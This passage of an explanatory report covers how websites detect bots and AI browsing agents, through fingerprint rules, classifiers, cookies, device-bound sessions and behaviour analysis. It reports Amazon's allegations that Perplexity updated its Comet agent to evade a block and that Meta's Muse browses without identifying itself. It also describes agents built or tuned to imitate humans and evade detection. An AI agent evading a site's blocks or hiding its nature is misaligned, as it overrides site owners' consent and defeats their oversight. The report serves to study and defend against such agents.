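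Other rules compare requests over time. They flag a request that reports six processor cores if every earlier request with the same cookie reported four. They also flag a request if its network address has previously appeared only with other time zones.

The table gives the share of bot requests that each detector missed, with and without the rules:

| Rules added to the detector | DataDome | BotD |
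|---|---|---|
| None | 44.56% | 52.93% |
| Contradictions over time | 43.47% | 51.91% |
| Contradictions within a request | 23.96% | 29.67% |
| Both | 23.12% | 29.14% |

Together the rules cut the traffic that evaded DataDome by 48.11% and the traffic that evaded BotD by 44.95%. Nearly all of the improvement came from detecting contradictions within a single request, which a site can check on a first visit. The rules raised DataDome's detection rate from 16% to 66% for one of the two services that had got past both detectors, but only from 3% to 8% for the other.

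To check that the rules worked beyond the requests they came from, the researchers derived them again from 80% of the data and tested them on the remaining 20%. Detection fell by less than half a percentage point. But both portions came from the same services in the same three months, so the result does not show how the rules would perform against other bots. The sellers and the detectors may also have changed in the three years since then.

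Venugopalan and colleagues measured false alarms by sharing another address on the site with students at their university. The rules correctly passed 96.84% of the students' 2,206 requests and flagged the other 3.16%, about 70 requests. The researchers think these came from students experimenting with tools that change the user agent. A few students could have sent all 70, so the false alarm rate among the general public may be much higher or lower.

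### How many flagged visitors are bots

At a false-positive rate of 3.16%, a site would flag 31,600 of every million visits by people. As with proxies, the share of correct flags depends on how common bots are. If bots make up a share p of all visits, and the detector flags a share d of the bots and a share f of the people, then

share of flagged visits that are bots = pd ÷ (pd + (1 − p)f)

DataDome and the rules together detected 76.88% of the bots in the experiment, so d is 0.7688 and f is 0.0316. For a site with a million visits in total, the formula gives:

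| Bots among all visits | Bots flagged | People flagged | Share of flagged visits that are bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1,538 | 31,537 | 4.6% |
| 1% | 7,688 | 31,284 | 19.7% |
| 5% | 38,440 | 30,020 | 56.1% |
| 10% | 76,880 | 28,440 | 73.0% |
| 30% | 230,640 | 22,120 | 91.2% |
| 50% | 384,400 | 15,800 | 96.1% |

Most flags are correct when bots make up more than about 4% of visits. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the 3.16% counts only the rules' errors, and DataDome would add some errors of its own.

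Published estimates put bots at about a third or more of all web traffic, which would place a typical site near the bottom of the table. However, many of those bots identify themselves or cannot run JavaScript, so a site can deal with them before it compares any attributes. The remaining disguised bots may be a much smaller share of the visitors it still has to judge. For browsing agents alone, Packer's count of 0.2% of visitors corresponds to the first row, where people would make more than 95% of the flagged visits.

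A second check can improve these odds considerably. Suppose a site flags only visits that fail both checks, each check has the error rates above, and their errors are unrelated. At 1% bots, the site would flag 5,911 bots and 989 people, so 86% of its flags would be correct. It would also miss more bots, since a bot must fail both checks to be flagged. In practice the improvement would probably be smaller, because an unusual browser that fails one check is more likely to fail the other.

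The right response to a flagged visitor also depends on how heavily scrapers are targeting the site. A site under heavy attack might reasonably refuse every flagged visitor for a time, but the same policy on a site with few scrapers would mostly turn away human readers.

### Telling one agent from another

A site can treat some agents differently from others only if it can tell which one is visiting. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether sites can identify visiting agents. The paper first appeared in June 2026, and its current version uses later models, including OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.

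The researchers ran six agents 30 times each through seven web pages with small tasks. One task was to submit an email address, and another involved a button that appeared only when the pointer was over a panel. Thirty people did the same tasks, and three conventional crawlers (Heritrix, Nutch and Scrapy) each visited the site 30 times. The researchers then used a classifier to identify each visitor from the timing of its requests, its TLS connection, its HTTP headers or its behaviour on the page. The table shows the results for the first three. The F1 score combines the share of a visitor's sessions that the classifier identified with the share of its identifications of that visitor that were correct, and 1 is a perfect score.

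| Visitor | Request timing | TLS connection | Headers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen | 0.716 | 0.565 | 0.983 |
| Browser-Use | 0.750 | 0.984 | 1.000 |
| ChatGPT | 0.949 | 0.462 | 0.439 |
| Claude | 0.903 | 0.484 | 0.556 |
| Gemini | 0.900 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Skyvern | 0.793 | 0.984 | 0.966 |
| People | 0.542 | 0.966 | 0.952 |
| Conventional crawlers | 0.984–1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Connection and header data separated people from agents well, but could not reliably distinguish between the agents of the three large AI companies. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT had almost identical network fingerprints, and the classifier never recognised Gemini from either type of data. When it used measurements of behaviour on the page, alone or combined with the connection and header data, it identified every agent and every person correctly.

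Contradictory headers also helped to detect AI agents. In 89% of Browser-Use's requests, the headers describing how the request began did not fit together as a real browser's would. AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents, usually named one browser in its user agent and a different one in another header.

Some of the differences between the agents may come from the machines that ran them. The strongest TLS signal in the study was the order of the ciphers, which Chromium changes depending on whether the processor has built-in support for a common cipher. This order divided the agents into two groups, perhaps only because they ran on two kinds of computer, so the same agent could look different on another machine.

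To protect participants' privacy, Kang and colleagues had them all use one of the researchers' laptops, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise that laptop. When the researchers removed the features most likely to reveal the source of the traffic, the score for people fell from 0.966 to 0.836 for TLS and from 0.952 to 0.938 for headers. This suggests that the laptop accounts for only part of the result, but the experiment cannot show how well the method would recognise people using different devices.

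A website also has to classify a visitor before the visit ends. After three requests, the average F1 score with all the measurements combined was just above 0.6. That might be enough to choose which visitors to watch more closely, but a scraper that takes only one or two pages from each IP address would already have left. The classifier can only assign visitors to the kinds in its training data, and the researchers did not test it on later versions of the agents or on agents that tried to disguise themselves.

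Even a correct match names only the software. Anyone can run Browser-Use, so recognising it does not reveal who sent it.

### Privacy and unusual browsers

The attributes that expose a bot can also be used to track people, because a rare combination of them works much like a cookie that the visitor cannot delete. The 56 students in the study by Wang and colleagues produced 57 different fingerprints. The most common one covered an eighth of the sessions, so several students probably shared it, while others had more than one fingerprint. Even so, a site could probably have recognised many of the students if they had come back.

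JA4 itself is less intrusive, since many people share the same few codes. Some methods released with it reveal more. One estimates a client's distance from its reply times, and measurements from several places can narrow the client's location to the area of a city. Another computes a code from a visitor's cookies, which lets a site follow that visitor from page to page. This code still singles out one person, although APNIC presents it as a way to avoid storing sensitive personal details.

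Venugopalan and colleagues argue that bot detection can coexist with protection against tracking. A tracker has to distinguish each person from everyone else, so changing even one attribute makes tracking harder. Because a detector only has to distinguish people from programs, it may still catch a bot that changes one attribute by checking another. The argument is sound for rules that flag impossible devices, since such rules need no record of who the visitor is. It is weaker for rules that compare requests over time, because the site must first recognise a returning device. The researchers acknowledge that stronger detection could rely on more attributes or on unchangeable physical traits of the hardware, and that both would threaten privacy.

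They tested their rules on several browsers and extensions that protect privacy. Safari caused no false alarms, and neither did Chrome with the uBlock Origin or Adblock Plus extensions, because these block trackers without altering the browser's attributes. Brave, which does alter some of them, passed the checks within each request but failed some of the checks that compare requests over time, because it kept its cookies while the number of processor cores and the amount of memory appeared to change. DataDome had a false-positive rate of 41% on Brave, while BotD raised no false alarms.

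Tor Browser fared worst. It relays traffic through other computers to hide where its user is, so the time zone it reported did not match the location of the network address. The rules and DataDome flagged every request from it, but BotD flagged none. People who connect through a VPN server in another country can create the same mismatch.

Venugopalan and colleagues expect few people to be affected, since Brave has about 1% of the browser market and Tor probably less. But 1% of a million visits is 10,000, and the errors fall on the same people repeatedly. An average false-positive rate does not show this, because a detector that wrongly flags 3% of visits could inconvenience everyone occasionally or shut out a small group completely.

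The researchers recommend giving flagged visitors a CAPTCHA instead of blocking them, and storing the result in a cookie so that people do not have to solve one each time. This would help most people with unusual browsers, but those who delete their cookies for privacy would have to solve another CAPTCHA on their next visit.

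## Cookies, sessions and stolen logins

A site can use cookies to filter out simple bots and keep people logged in, as well as to spare them a second CAPTCHA.

### What a cookie check tests

In a strict cookie check, the site responds to a visitor's first request with a cookie and an instruction to request the page again. The server then checks that the second request includes a cookie it issued recently. A program that ignores cookies fails this check.

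Passing a cookie check shows only that the client can store and return a short piece of text. If a script on the page creates the cookie, the client must also run JavaScript, which plain HTTP programs cannot do. A clearance cookie is harder to get, because the site issues it only after the visitor passes a challenge, such as a CAPTCHA or a proof-of-work puzzle. Until the cookie expires, the site accepts it in place of a new challenge.

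A real browser stores cookies and runs scripts automatically, whether a person or a program controls it. In the 2026 tests of bot controls by Fayolle and colleagues, each site gave visitors a cookie on arrival. A visit counted as successful only if the agent returned the cookie with a completed form that included an identifier generated by the live page. An agent working from a stored copy of the page would have failed. Some of the six browsing agents succeeded against every control.

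The lifetime of a clearance cookie determines how long a visitor can browse before facing another challenge. If the cookie lasts 30 minutes and a program requests one page a second, it can fetch 1,800 pages after passing one challenge. A shorter lifetime would reduce that number but interrupt people with challenges more often. The site can instead cap the number of requests it accepts with each cookie.

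A site can also compare a scraper's requests over time if the scraper keeps its cookie, but such comparisons exposed few additional bots in tests by Venugopalan and colleagues.

Cookie checks can turn away welcome visitors too. Some people block cookies for privacy, and a site has to exempt any search crawler that does not return them.

### Whose session a program uses

A valid session cookie does not tell the site who is using it or with whose permission. Discussions of AI agents often run together three situations that call for different responses:

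| Situation | Who started the session | Who has agreed to its use | What the site is likely to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| A scraper uses its own session | The scraper's operator | The operator; the site may forbid scraping | One visitor requesting many pages |
| An agent works in its user's session | The account holder | The account holder; the site may object | A familiar account, often on its usual device |
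| An outsider hijacks a session | The victim | Neither the victim nor the site | A familiar account, often on a new device |

When a scraper uses its own session, the site has issued the cookie to it, perhaps mistaking it for a person. No one's login has been stolen, and any dispute is about what the scraper copies. When an agent works in its user's session, the user has logged in and then let the agent control the browser. In session hijacking, an outsider copies the victim's cookie and uses it to act as the victim.

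When a user lets a cloud agent log in for them, the login can look stolen because a familiar account is being opened on an unfamiliar machine in a data centre. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports Amazon's complaint that Meta's agent, Muse, does not identify itself while browsing and appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had said when it launched Muse that the agent "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods". According to Meta, whatever users share is kept in secure storage, and the agent can use it without seeing it.

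### How a stolen cookie opens an account

A site usually checks a person's password once, at login, perhaps with a second factor such as a code from a phone. It then issues a session cookie so it doesn't have to repeat the check on every page. Engineers call this cookie a bearer token, because the site accepts it from anyone who presents it. A thief who copies the cookie needs neither the password nor the second factor, since the victim has already supplied both.

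*Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials*, a Google post by Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger (2026), describes how thieves typically get these tokens. Someone downloads malware by mistake, and it copies cookies from the browser's files or memory and sends them to the thief's server. The malware can also wait for the person to log in to other accounts. Thieves then use, trade or sell the access. According to the post, software alone cannot reliably prevent this copying on any operating system.

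CircleCI, a company that builds and tests other companies' software, reported in January 2023 that malware on an engineer's laptop had stolen a session cookie from a login protected by two-factor authentication. The intruder used the cookie to impersonate the engineer from another location, reached some of CircleCI's production systems, and took customers' access tokens and keys.

Better login security may make the theft of session tokens more common. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops alternatives to passwords, expects attackers who can't get past the login page to try stealing the tokens that sites issue after users log in.

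There is little evidence that AI plays a part in session hijacking. Ackerman and colleagues attribute it to malware and do not mention AI. The security researcher Helme, in *Device Bound Session Credentials making stolen cookies useless*, relays a similar account from Microsoft. There appears to be no well-documented public case of a browsing agent or AI-driven scraper stealing and using a session cookie. Amazon's accusations against AI shopping agents concern access that the account holder had allowed, not stolen cookies.

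A stolen login is of little use for copying a shop's public catalogue. It is valuable for pages that only the account holder can open, such as orders, messages and saved addresses. If a site relaxes its bot controls for logged-in visitors, it also relaxes them for anyone using a stolen login.

### Limiting what a session can do

Shorter cookie lifetimes give a thief less time to use a stolen cookie. If a cookie lasts 30 days and is stolen at a random point in that period, the thief has access for 15 days on average. If it lasts one hour, the average falls to 30 minutes, but people would have to log in every hour. Malware that remains on the victim's computer could also copy each new cookie.

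A site can let sessions last a long time but ask for the password or second factor again before sensitive actions, such as paying, changing a delivery address or exporting data. A thief who has only the cookie cannot complete those actions, but can still read every page that doesn't require another check. Someone shopping through an agent can answer the prompt personally, and the shop may accept this because a person has approved the purchase, even if an agent chose the product.

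Sites can also raise an alarm when a session changes device or network. If a session starts in Chrome on a Mac in Leeds and continues ten minutes later on a Linux server abroad, the site has good reason to require a new login. Smaller changes are weaker evidence of theft. A phone switches networks when its owner leaves home, a VPN can make someone appear to be in another country, and a browser update can alter the fingerprint. Ackerman and colleagues note that these alarms go off only after the theft, and that persistent attackers could often get around them.

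Account limits restrict how much anyone can copy through one login. If a shop allows 500 pages a day per account, copying a million pages in one day takes 2,000 accounts. The limit hinders a scraper more when accounts are harder to open, for example because each one needs a payment card. It would also slow a thief copying a large amount of data through one stolen session, but it would not stop the thief from reading a single victim's messages.

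The case for these four measures rests largely on such reasoning. Trials that measure their effect on scraping or session theft are hard to find. The best settings probably differ greatly between a bank and a news site.

### Cookies tied to a device

Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) let a site use very short cookie lifetimes without making people log in repeatedly. According to Report URI, a web-security service that has adopted DBSC, the site prompts the browser to start a bound session when someone logs in. The browser then uses the computer's security hardware to create a pair of keys. The private key stays in the hardware, and the browser sends the public key to the site.

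The site then issues a cookie that soon expires. To get the next one, the browser must sign a message with the private key, which it does in the background, and the site checks the signature with the public key. Someone who has copied the cookie to another computer cannot produce the signature, so the stolen cookie soon stops working.

DBSC gives each session its own key, so the keys don't give sites a new way to track people. Two sites cannot compare keys to learn that they share a visitor, and one site cannot use them to link a person's separate sessions.

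#### Deployment in 2026

Google made Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) publicly available in Chrome on Windows in April 2026. Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026) announced on 28 May that DBSC was on by default for Windows users of Google Workspace, the company's office software. Websites must add support on their servers before their users benefit.

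The Mac version has reached people more slowly. Helme found, in *Device Bound Session Credentials lands in Chrome on macOS*, that his copy of Chrome was in a comparison group for which Google had switched off the component that creates the keys. Report URI, where Helme works on the system, was then offering DBSC to 10% of its users. According to Report URI, no browser except Chrome had released DBSC.

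The only evidence that DBSC reduces theft comes from Google, which developed it. Ackerman and colleagues report "a significant reduction in session theft" for protected sessions but do not give a figure or explain how they measured it. There is good reason to expect some reduction because of how DBSC works, but its size is unknown, and thieves may have moved to accounts without the protection.

Live use has also exposed faults. Helme's *Everything I learned shipping Device Bound Session Credentials* describes problems that logged people out at random and one that could freeze a browser tab. Two others turned a bound session back into an ordinary one while everything appeared to work. Site operators who missed this would believe their users were protected, even though a stolen cookie would still open their accounts.

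Some sessions lose the protection by design. On a computer without suitable hardware, Chrome logs the person in with an ordinary cookie. According to Google's developer guide *Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)*, Chrome also falls back to a long-lived cookie in certain situations if the site has provided one. This keeps people logged in but leaves those sessions as exposed to theft as before.

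#### What device binding leaves open

W3C's draft standard *Device Bound Session Credentials* aims to reduce session theft rather than end it. A thief can still use a copied cookie until it expires. Malware that is still running on the victim's computer can keep obtaining new cookies, because the security hardware will sign for programs on that machine.

DBSC has no effect on a scraper that uses its own session. The scraper's browser creates its own key and renews its cookie, just as any visitor's browser would. DBSC checks whether a session is still on the device where it began, and a scraper's session normally is.

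An agent on its user's own computer passes for the same reason. The login is genuine, the cookie has never left the machine, and Chrome can sign for each renewal whether the person or the agent is clicking. The device and network are familiar, so checks for changes in them are not triggered. A typical shopping trip also stays well below any reasonable limit per account. Asking for the password again brings the person back briefly but does not show whether an agent handled the rest of the visit.

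DBSC could have more effect on cloud agents. If a company copied a customer's bound cookie from a laptop to its own servers, the session there would soon end. The agent would need to log in separately, and the site could then apply different rules to that session.

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

A lawsuit over Comet, Perplexity's web browser, tests whether a shop can use the law to exclude an agent that is hard for its bot controls to recognise. Comet runs on the user's computer and has an optional assistant that can shop in the user's Amazon account. Perplexity says that login details stay on the user's device and never reach its servers (Insurance Journal, 2025).

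When a user asks the assistant to find a product, it takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for the next step. The browser on the user's computer carries out the step and communicates with Amazon.

In its complaint, Amazon alleged that it blocked Perplexity's Comet from customers' accounts on 19 August 2025 and that Perplexity released an update to evade the block within 24 hours, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. Kaba (2025), in *Demand to Cease and Desist*, a letter written for Amazon on 31 October, accused Perplexity of refusing "to operate transparently" and told it to stop using Comet's agents in the store. Amazon sued in November.

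#### The arguments

Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against computer intrusion, and on a similar California law. The federal act was also at issue in the hiQ case. Amazon argued that Perplexity kept entering customers' private accounts after Amazon refused permission, and that Perplexity could not blame its users because its own servers directed the agent. MediaPost's *Perplexity Presses Appeals Court To Scrap Amazon Ban* reports that Amazon compared blaming the users to blaming the postman for delivering a mail bomb.

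Perplexity replied that "the only relevant access to Amazon's servers was by users" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). It said that none of its computers had contacted Amazon's servers and that the assistant acted only at the user's direction. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Perplexity also drew a comparison with Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in an address and payment details at checkout. Amazon answered that an agent does far more than a traditional browser, and that Perplexity had described the assistant as behaving like an efficient human shopper.

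Both companies have commercial interests in the outcome. Perplexity accused Amazon of caring more about showing people advertisements than making shopping easier. Amazon is also developing its own shopping tools, including an assistant called Rufus.

#### The rulings

Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots* (2026) reports that a judge issued a temporary order on 9 March to stop Comet's agent from making purchases on Amazon, though the judge considered it a close question. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, paused the order while it considered Perplexity's appeal.

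On 4 August, three Ninth Circuit judges overturned the order. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains their reasoning. To break the federal law, a person must "access" a computer, which means gaining entry to it. The judges found that the user enters Amazon's servers, with the assistant's help. Perplexity receives screenshots and sends instructions, but those acts alone do not count as entry. The assistant could not be responsible either, because it is a tool and the law applies to people and organisations.

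The judges also worried that if Perplexity had broken the law by sending instructions, shoppers who used it might face criminal charges for helping. They preferred to read an unclear criminal law narrowly, and thought Amazon's interpretation was far from the law's purpose of preventing hacking. They reached the same result under the Californian law, although it defines access more broadly.

The ruling depends heavily on where Comet runs. The judges took their technical description largely from a brief by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, and several other organisations, and said that EFF described the system "most clearly". WSGR Data Advisor recommends that companies offering agents avoid connecting their own computers directly to the sites their agents visit.

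McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the decision but notes that it leaves much open. The judges decided only whether Amazon was likely to win under the two computer-intrusion laws, not whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds. They confirmed in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Eric Goldman, a law professor whose blog published McCarthy's article, asks whether Amazon could now pursue the users instead, since the court regards them as the ones who entered Amazon's servers.

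On 10 September, the Ninth Circuit rejected another attempt by Amazon to block Comet, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The August ruling therefore stands, and the lawsuit continues in the lower court. Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. Constantin reports that it relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with evidence from its own servers. If Amazon can prove that the court misunderstood how Comet communicates, part of the reasoning in Perplexity's favour could be undermined.

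The ruling did not require Amazon to allow agents, and the company began blocking Muse the evening before it filed the new complaint. Meta had declined a request to remove Amazon from the service. People who sent Muse to the store saw a message that an unauthorised agent was violating terms they had accepted as customers. Muse runs on a virtual machine in the cloud, which distinguishes it from Comet on the point that mattered most to the appeals court. A court could therefore find that Meta itself accesses Amazon's servers, even at a customer's request.

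## Imitated typing, mouse movement and scrolling

When a browsing agent works in its owner's browser, its network address, fingerprints and login can all look normal. But the agent still has to fill in forms, click buttons and scroll, and a script on the page can record how it does so. Behaviour checks use these recordings to distinguish people from programs.

### From recorded events to a decision

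Besides keystrokes, scrolling and pointer movements, scripts on a page can record every click and change to a text field, and when the visitor pastes text or switches tabs. If the site combines the records from several pages, it can work out the order in which the visitor opened them and how long each stayed open.

A single event reveals little, so the site summarises each visit as a set of numbers, called features. Typing features include how long each key is held down, the time between keystrokes, and how much both vary. Pointer features describe the length and curvature of the path before a click, and scrolling features describe the distance and duration of each burst. Kang and colleagues calculated 108 behavioural features for each visit, including some that recorded which pages the visitor had opened.

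A classifier then turns the features into a decision. Most of the studies in this field use decision trees, which apply a series of yes-or-no tests. A tree might check whether the visitor pasted any text, then whether the pointer moved before the first click. XGBoost, a popular method, adds up the results of many small trees, each built to correct the errors of the earlier ones. This gives each kind of visitor a score, and the classifier chooses the kind with the highest. The method derives the tests from sessions that researchers have already labelled.

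### Imitation before AI agents

Behaviour checks are much older than browsing agents. According to *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues, 2026), early defences relied on CAPTCHAs, and detectors began to examine mouse movements and keystrokes as bots improved. The simplest bots moved the pointer in straight lines, which made them easy to recognise.

Researchers soon used machine learning to produce more convincing imitations. *BeCAPTCHA-Mouse* (2022) used one neural network to generate pointer paths and another to try to tell them from real ones. Its developers then used the generated paths to train better bot detectors. *DMTG* (2024) generated paths with a diffusion model, the type of system behind many image generators, and tested them against commercial CAPTCHAs. Its developers reported that the paths closely resembled human movement and were less likely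 to reveal a bot.

Work on typing followed a similar course. *QUACK! Making the (Rubber) Ducky Talk* (2026), a study of detecting devices that pose as keyboards, cites a 2015 model that forged key timings. *Keystroke Dynamics* (2023), a survey, describes forgeries based on samples of a particular person's typing, and detectors that learned to distinguish them from genuine typing. Those forgeries were meant to defeat systems that recognise people by their typing. A web bot has an easier task because it only has to pass as human, not as a particular person.

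### A test of seven agents

In May 2026, Wang and colleagues published a controlled study comparing people with seven browsing agents: OpenAI's Atlas browser and ChatGPT Agent, Claude's Chrome extension, Perplexity's Comet, Meta's Manus, and the open-source agents Browser-Use and Skyvern.

Each agent visited a honeysite 1,000 times. On each visit it booked a flight through a multi-page form, searched a shop for keyboards and put three in the cart, or read a forum discussion and posted a summary. Fifty-six undergraduates did the same tasks on their own computers and produced 546 sessions. Every visitor received a separate address on the site, so the researchers knew which person or agent had produced each recording.

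They trained XGBoost classifiers on four fifths of the sessions and tested them on the rest. The classifiers had to identify the particular agent as well as separate agents from people. The table gives the F1 scores, where 1 is perfect:

| What the classifier used | Agents only | Agents and people |
|---|---|---|
| Browser attributes | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Behaviour | 0.9993 | 0.9994 |
| Both | 1.0 | 1.0 |

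The score for behaviour alone is consistent with a single mistake in about 1,500 test sessions.

#### How the agents differed from people

ChatGPT Agent, Atlas and Comet pasted their text. Claude normally filled each field in one step, without keystrokes. In the forum task, all the agents had instructions to type instead of pasting, but only Claude changed its method. Browser-Use, Skyvern and Manus sent keystrokes, but much faster and more evenly than the students did.

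Two of the agents also used the delete key about as often as people, apparently for different reasons. Skyvern repeatedly typed a text, deleted it and typed another with the same meaning, perhaps because its model had produced several versions. Manus pressed delete before it started typing, probably to clear the field. ChatGPT Agent's browser fingerprint sometimes indicated a Mac, but the agent pasted with the Windows keyboard shortcut.

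Every agent's pointer jumped to where the agent clicked, whereas the students' pointers left a continuous trail across the page. The agents also scrolled in jumps. Skyvern and Manus mostly jumped straight to the element they needed, which suggests that their software had found it in the page's code. Others moved down the page in short steps, perhaps because they had to examine a new screenshot each time. The students' scrolling was smoother and usually lasted longer, although ChatGPT Agent scrolled further and for longer than they did.

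Two features improved the combined classifier most: whether the visitor had pasted text, and how much the curvature of the pointer's path varied. Neither would be enough alone, so a site has to consider several features together. Many people, for example, paste an address or let a password manager fill in a form.

#### How far the result extends

The near-perfect scores come from tests on the same three tasks that the researchers used for training. To see how the classifiers would cope with an unfamiliar task, Wang and colleagues left each one out of the training data in turn:

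| Task left out of training | Behaviour only | Behaviour and browser attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Forum | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Flight booking | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Shopping | 0.74 | 0.97 |

Behaviour depends heavily on what a visitor has to do on a page, so a site that adds a new form or redesigns its checkout may need new training data. The F1 score also counts confusion between two agents as an error, so the fall in the middle column does not show how many people the classifier mistook for agents.

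Browser attributes stay the same from one task to the next, which explains why the combined scores held up better. But the attributes also partly identified the computers, and the agents and students used different ones, so the combined classifier would probably do worse on a public site.

The experiment also used a closed set of seven agents, so the classifier would have to label a newer agent, such as Muse, as one of those seven or as a person. The researchers think some of the differences between agents and people may hold for other agents, but they did not test this.

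The students are a narrow sample of internet users, and only about 109 of their sessions were in the test set. Even if a classifier wrongly flags none of *n* independent human sessions, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. For 109 sessions that is 2.8%, enough for people to make up most of the flagged visitors on a site where agents are rare. The uncertainty is larger still because each student contributed about ten sessions, which are not independent.

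Detection also needed about three minutes of activity to reach its best accuracy from behaviour alone, or about one minute with browser attributes added. Most of the agents finished a whole task within three minutes, so a site that relied only on behaviour would reach that accuracy at about the time the visitor left.

#### Cloudflare's free controls

Wang and colleagues also put their site behind Cloudflare and turned on its two free controls for AI bots, one that applies rules to particular bots and one that blocks all AI crawlers. The controls fully blocked only Manus, and the other six agents completed their tasks. Manus identifies itself and is listed in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots, which is probably how Cloudflare recognised it.

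The controls also refused some requests from ClaudeBot, Perplexity-User and ChatGPT-User while the related agents were working. For Claude and Comet, these requests came from the companies' servers, not from the agents on the researchers' computers. Refusing them did not stop any of the agents from finishing.

FP-Agent, the researchers' own system, recognised all seven agents, but the comparison favours it because they had trained it on those same agents and that same site. The free controls seem to rely mostly on bots identifying themselves. Site owners who turn on a switch called "Block AI Bots" may therefore still let most browsing agents in.

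The case study did not cover Cloudflare's paid bot management. Cloudflare has since introduced Precursor, which *Introducing Precursor* (Elmore and Wolters) describes as a way to detect agents from continuous signals in the browser. Cloudflare's *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet* argues for judging visitors by their behaviour throughout a visit, because a check at one moment reveals too little.

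### Detectors that have never seen an agent

Many existing detectors classify visitors only as people or bots. To test how such detectors classify a browsing agent, Choudhary and colleagues trained four classifiers on recordings of people solving CAPTCHAs and on simulated sessions from older types of bot. They then ran the classifiers on 1,025 sessions in which Claude operated Chrome.

Three of the four classifiers classified 30–39% of the agent sessions as human. XGBoost detected every agent session, but the researchers consider this partly a coincidence, because the model relied on certain events that were missing from the agent's sessions.

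The researchers then trained three types of classifier with agents as a third category of visitor. All three caught every agent session in all ten repetitions. The improvement probably came more from the new examples than from the extra category. The researchers acknowledge that a detector with two categories would also catch agents if its training data labelled them as bots. The third category is still useful because it lets a site treat agents differently from other bots.

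Choudhary and colleagues next made the agent's pointer movements more human-like in several stages, and in the last stage the agent replayed paths recorded from real people. The classifiers still caught every session, because they relied on how the automation software produced events rather than on the shape of the path.

There are reasons to be cautious about the perfect scores. The people in the recordings were solving puzzles with a mouse, while the agent filled in forms, scrolled and read. Removing the features most closely tied to these tasks did not change the detection rate. But the two sets of recordings came from different systems, and a classifier may have learned to recognise that difference. The study covered only one company's model and one common way of automating a browser.

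### Default agents and determined imitators

Fayolle and colleagues say browsing agents can imitate human behaviour, and *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* noted in 2025 that newer models had begun to vary their mouse movements. Whether AI bots already pass for people depends on what a site checks. A bot's IP address and user agent may match a person's, but its typing, mouse movements and scrolling have usually been much less convincing.

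Kang and colleagues found more mixed evidence than Wang and colleagues. In Kang and colleagues' experiment, the agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did move the pointer from one click to the next and enter text one character at a time. The two groups tested different versions of these agents, so a sign that exposes one version may be absent from another.

Behaviour still distinguished every agent from the human participants in the experiment by Kang and colleagues, partly because of how the test site was designed. Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Skyvern skipped the last page in all 30 of their runs, and the classifier's features included which pages each visitor had opened. Among the agents, only AutoGen and Browser-Use clicked a button that appeared when the pointer was over a panel. An ordinary website has no fixed set of pages for every visitor to complete, so it would not provide such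 clear signs of an agent.

All these agents ran largely as their developers supplied them, and Wang and colleagues conclude that they were not actively trying to avoid detection. The results are therefore good evidence about ordinary agents but weak evidence about agents whose operators want to hide them. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot identify an agent that imitates people perfectly. *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent built to hide passed every check in the paper's own benchmark, although defenders might still be able to use the timing between its actions to detect it.

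None of these experiments measured how often scrapers on real websites imitate human behaviour. A behaviour check will probably catch many ordinary agents, but passing it does not prove that a visitor is human.

### Identifying the model behind an agent

Once a site knows that a visitor is an agent, the agent's behaviour may also reveal which language model is operating it. *Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 14 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and several from Google and Chinese companies. Across 1,050 tasks, the models answered questions on Wikipedia and looked for products on Amazon. A script recorded their clicks, scrolling, key presses and movements between pages.

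All the models used the same harness, the software that passes screenshots to the model and carries out its actions in the browser. Differences in behaviour therefore had to come mainly from the models. The researchers summarised each session in 41 features and trained an XGBoost classifier to identify the model from them.

The paper's headline figure of 96% is the F1 score for the most recognisable model, ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Lite, on one set of tasks. The average across all 14 models was 73–79%, depending on the tasks. Random guessing would score about 7%. The most useful features concerned timing, such as how long a model took to begin and how much its pauses varied. More capable models were no easier or harder to recognise than weaker ones.

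The classifier needed a fairly long visit. Its average score was 0.27 after ten recorded events, 0.56 after 50 and 0.72 after 100.

It was also sensitive to changes in the agent and its surroundings. Some of the tests in the table used fewer models, which makes guessing easier:

| What changed after training | Number of models | Score after the change | Random guessing | Score when trained on both conditions |
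|---|---|---|---|---|
| A different set of tasks on the same site | 14 | 0.41–0.56 | 0.07 | 0.71–0.81 |
| A different website | 14 | 0.26–0.30 | 0.07 | Not tested |
| A different harness | 6 | 0.10–0.21 | 0.17 | 0.74–0.81 |
| Different software for running the model | 3 | 0.83–0.84 | 0.33 | 0.94–0.97 |
| Instructions that set out how to browse | 4 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.91 |

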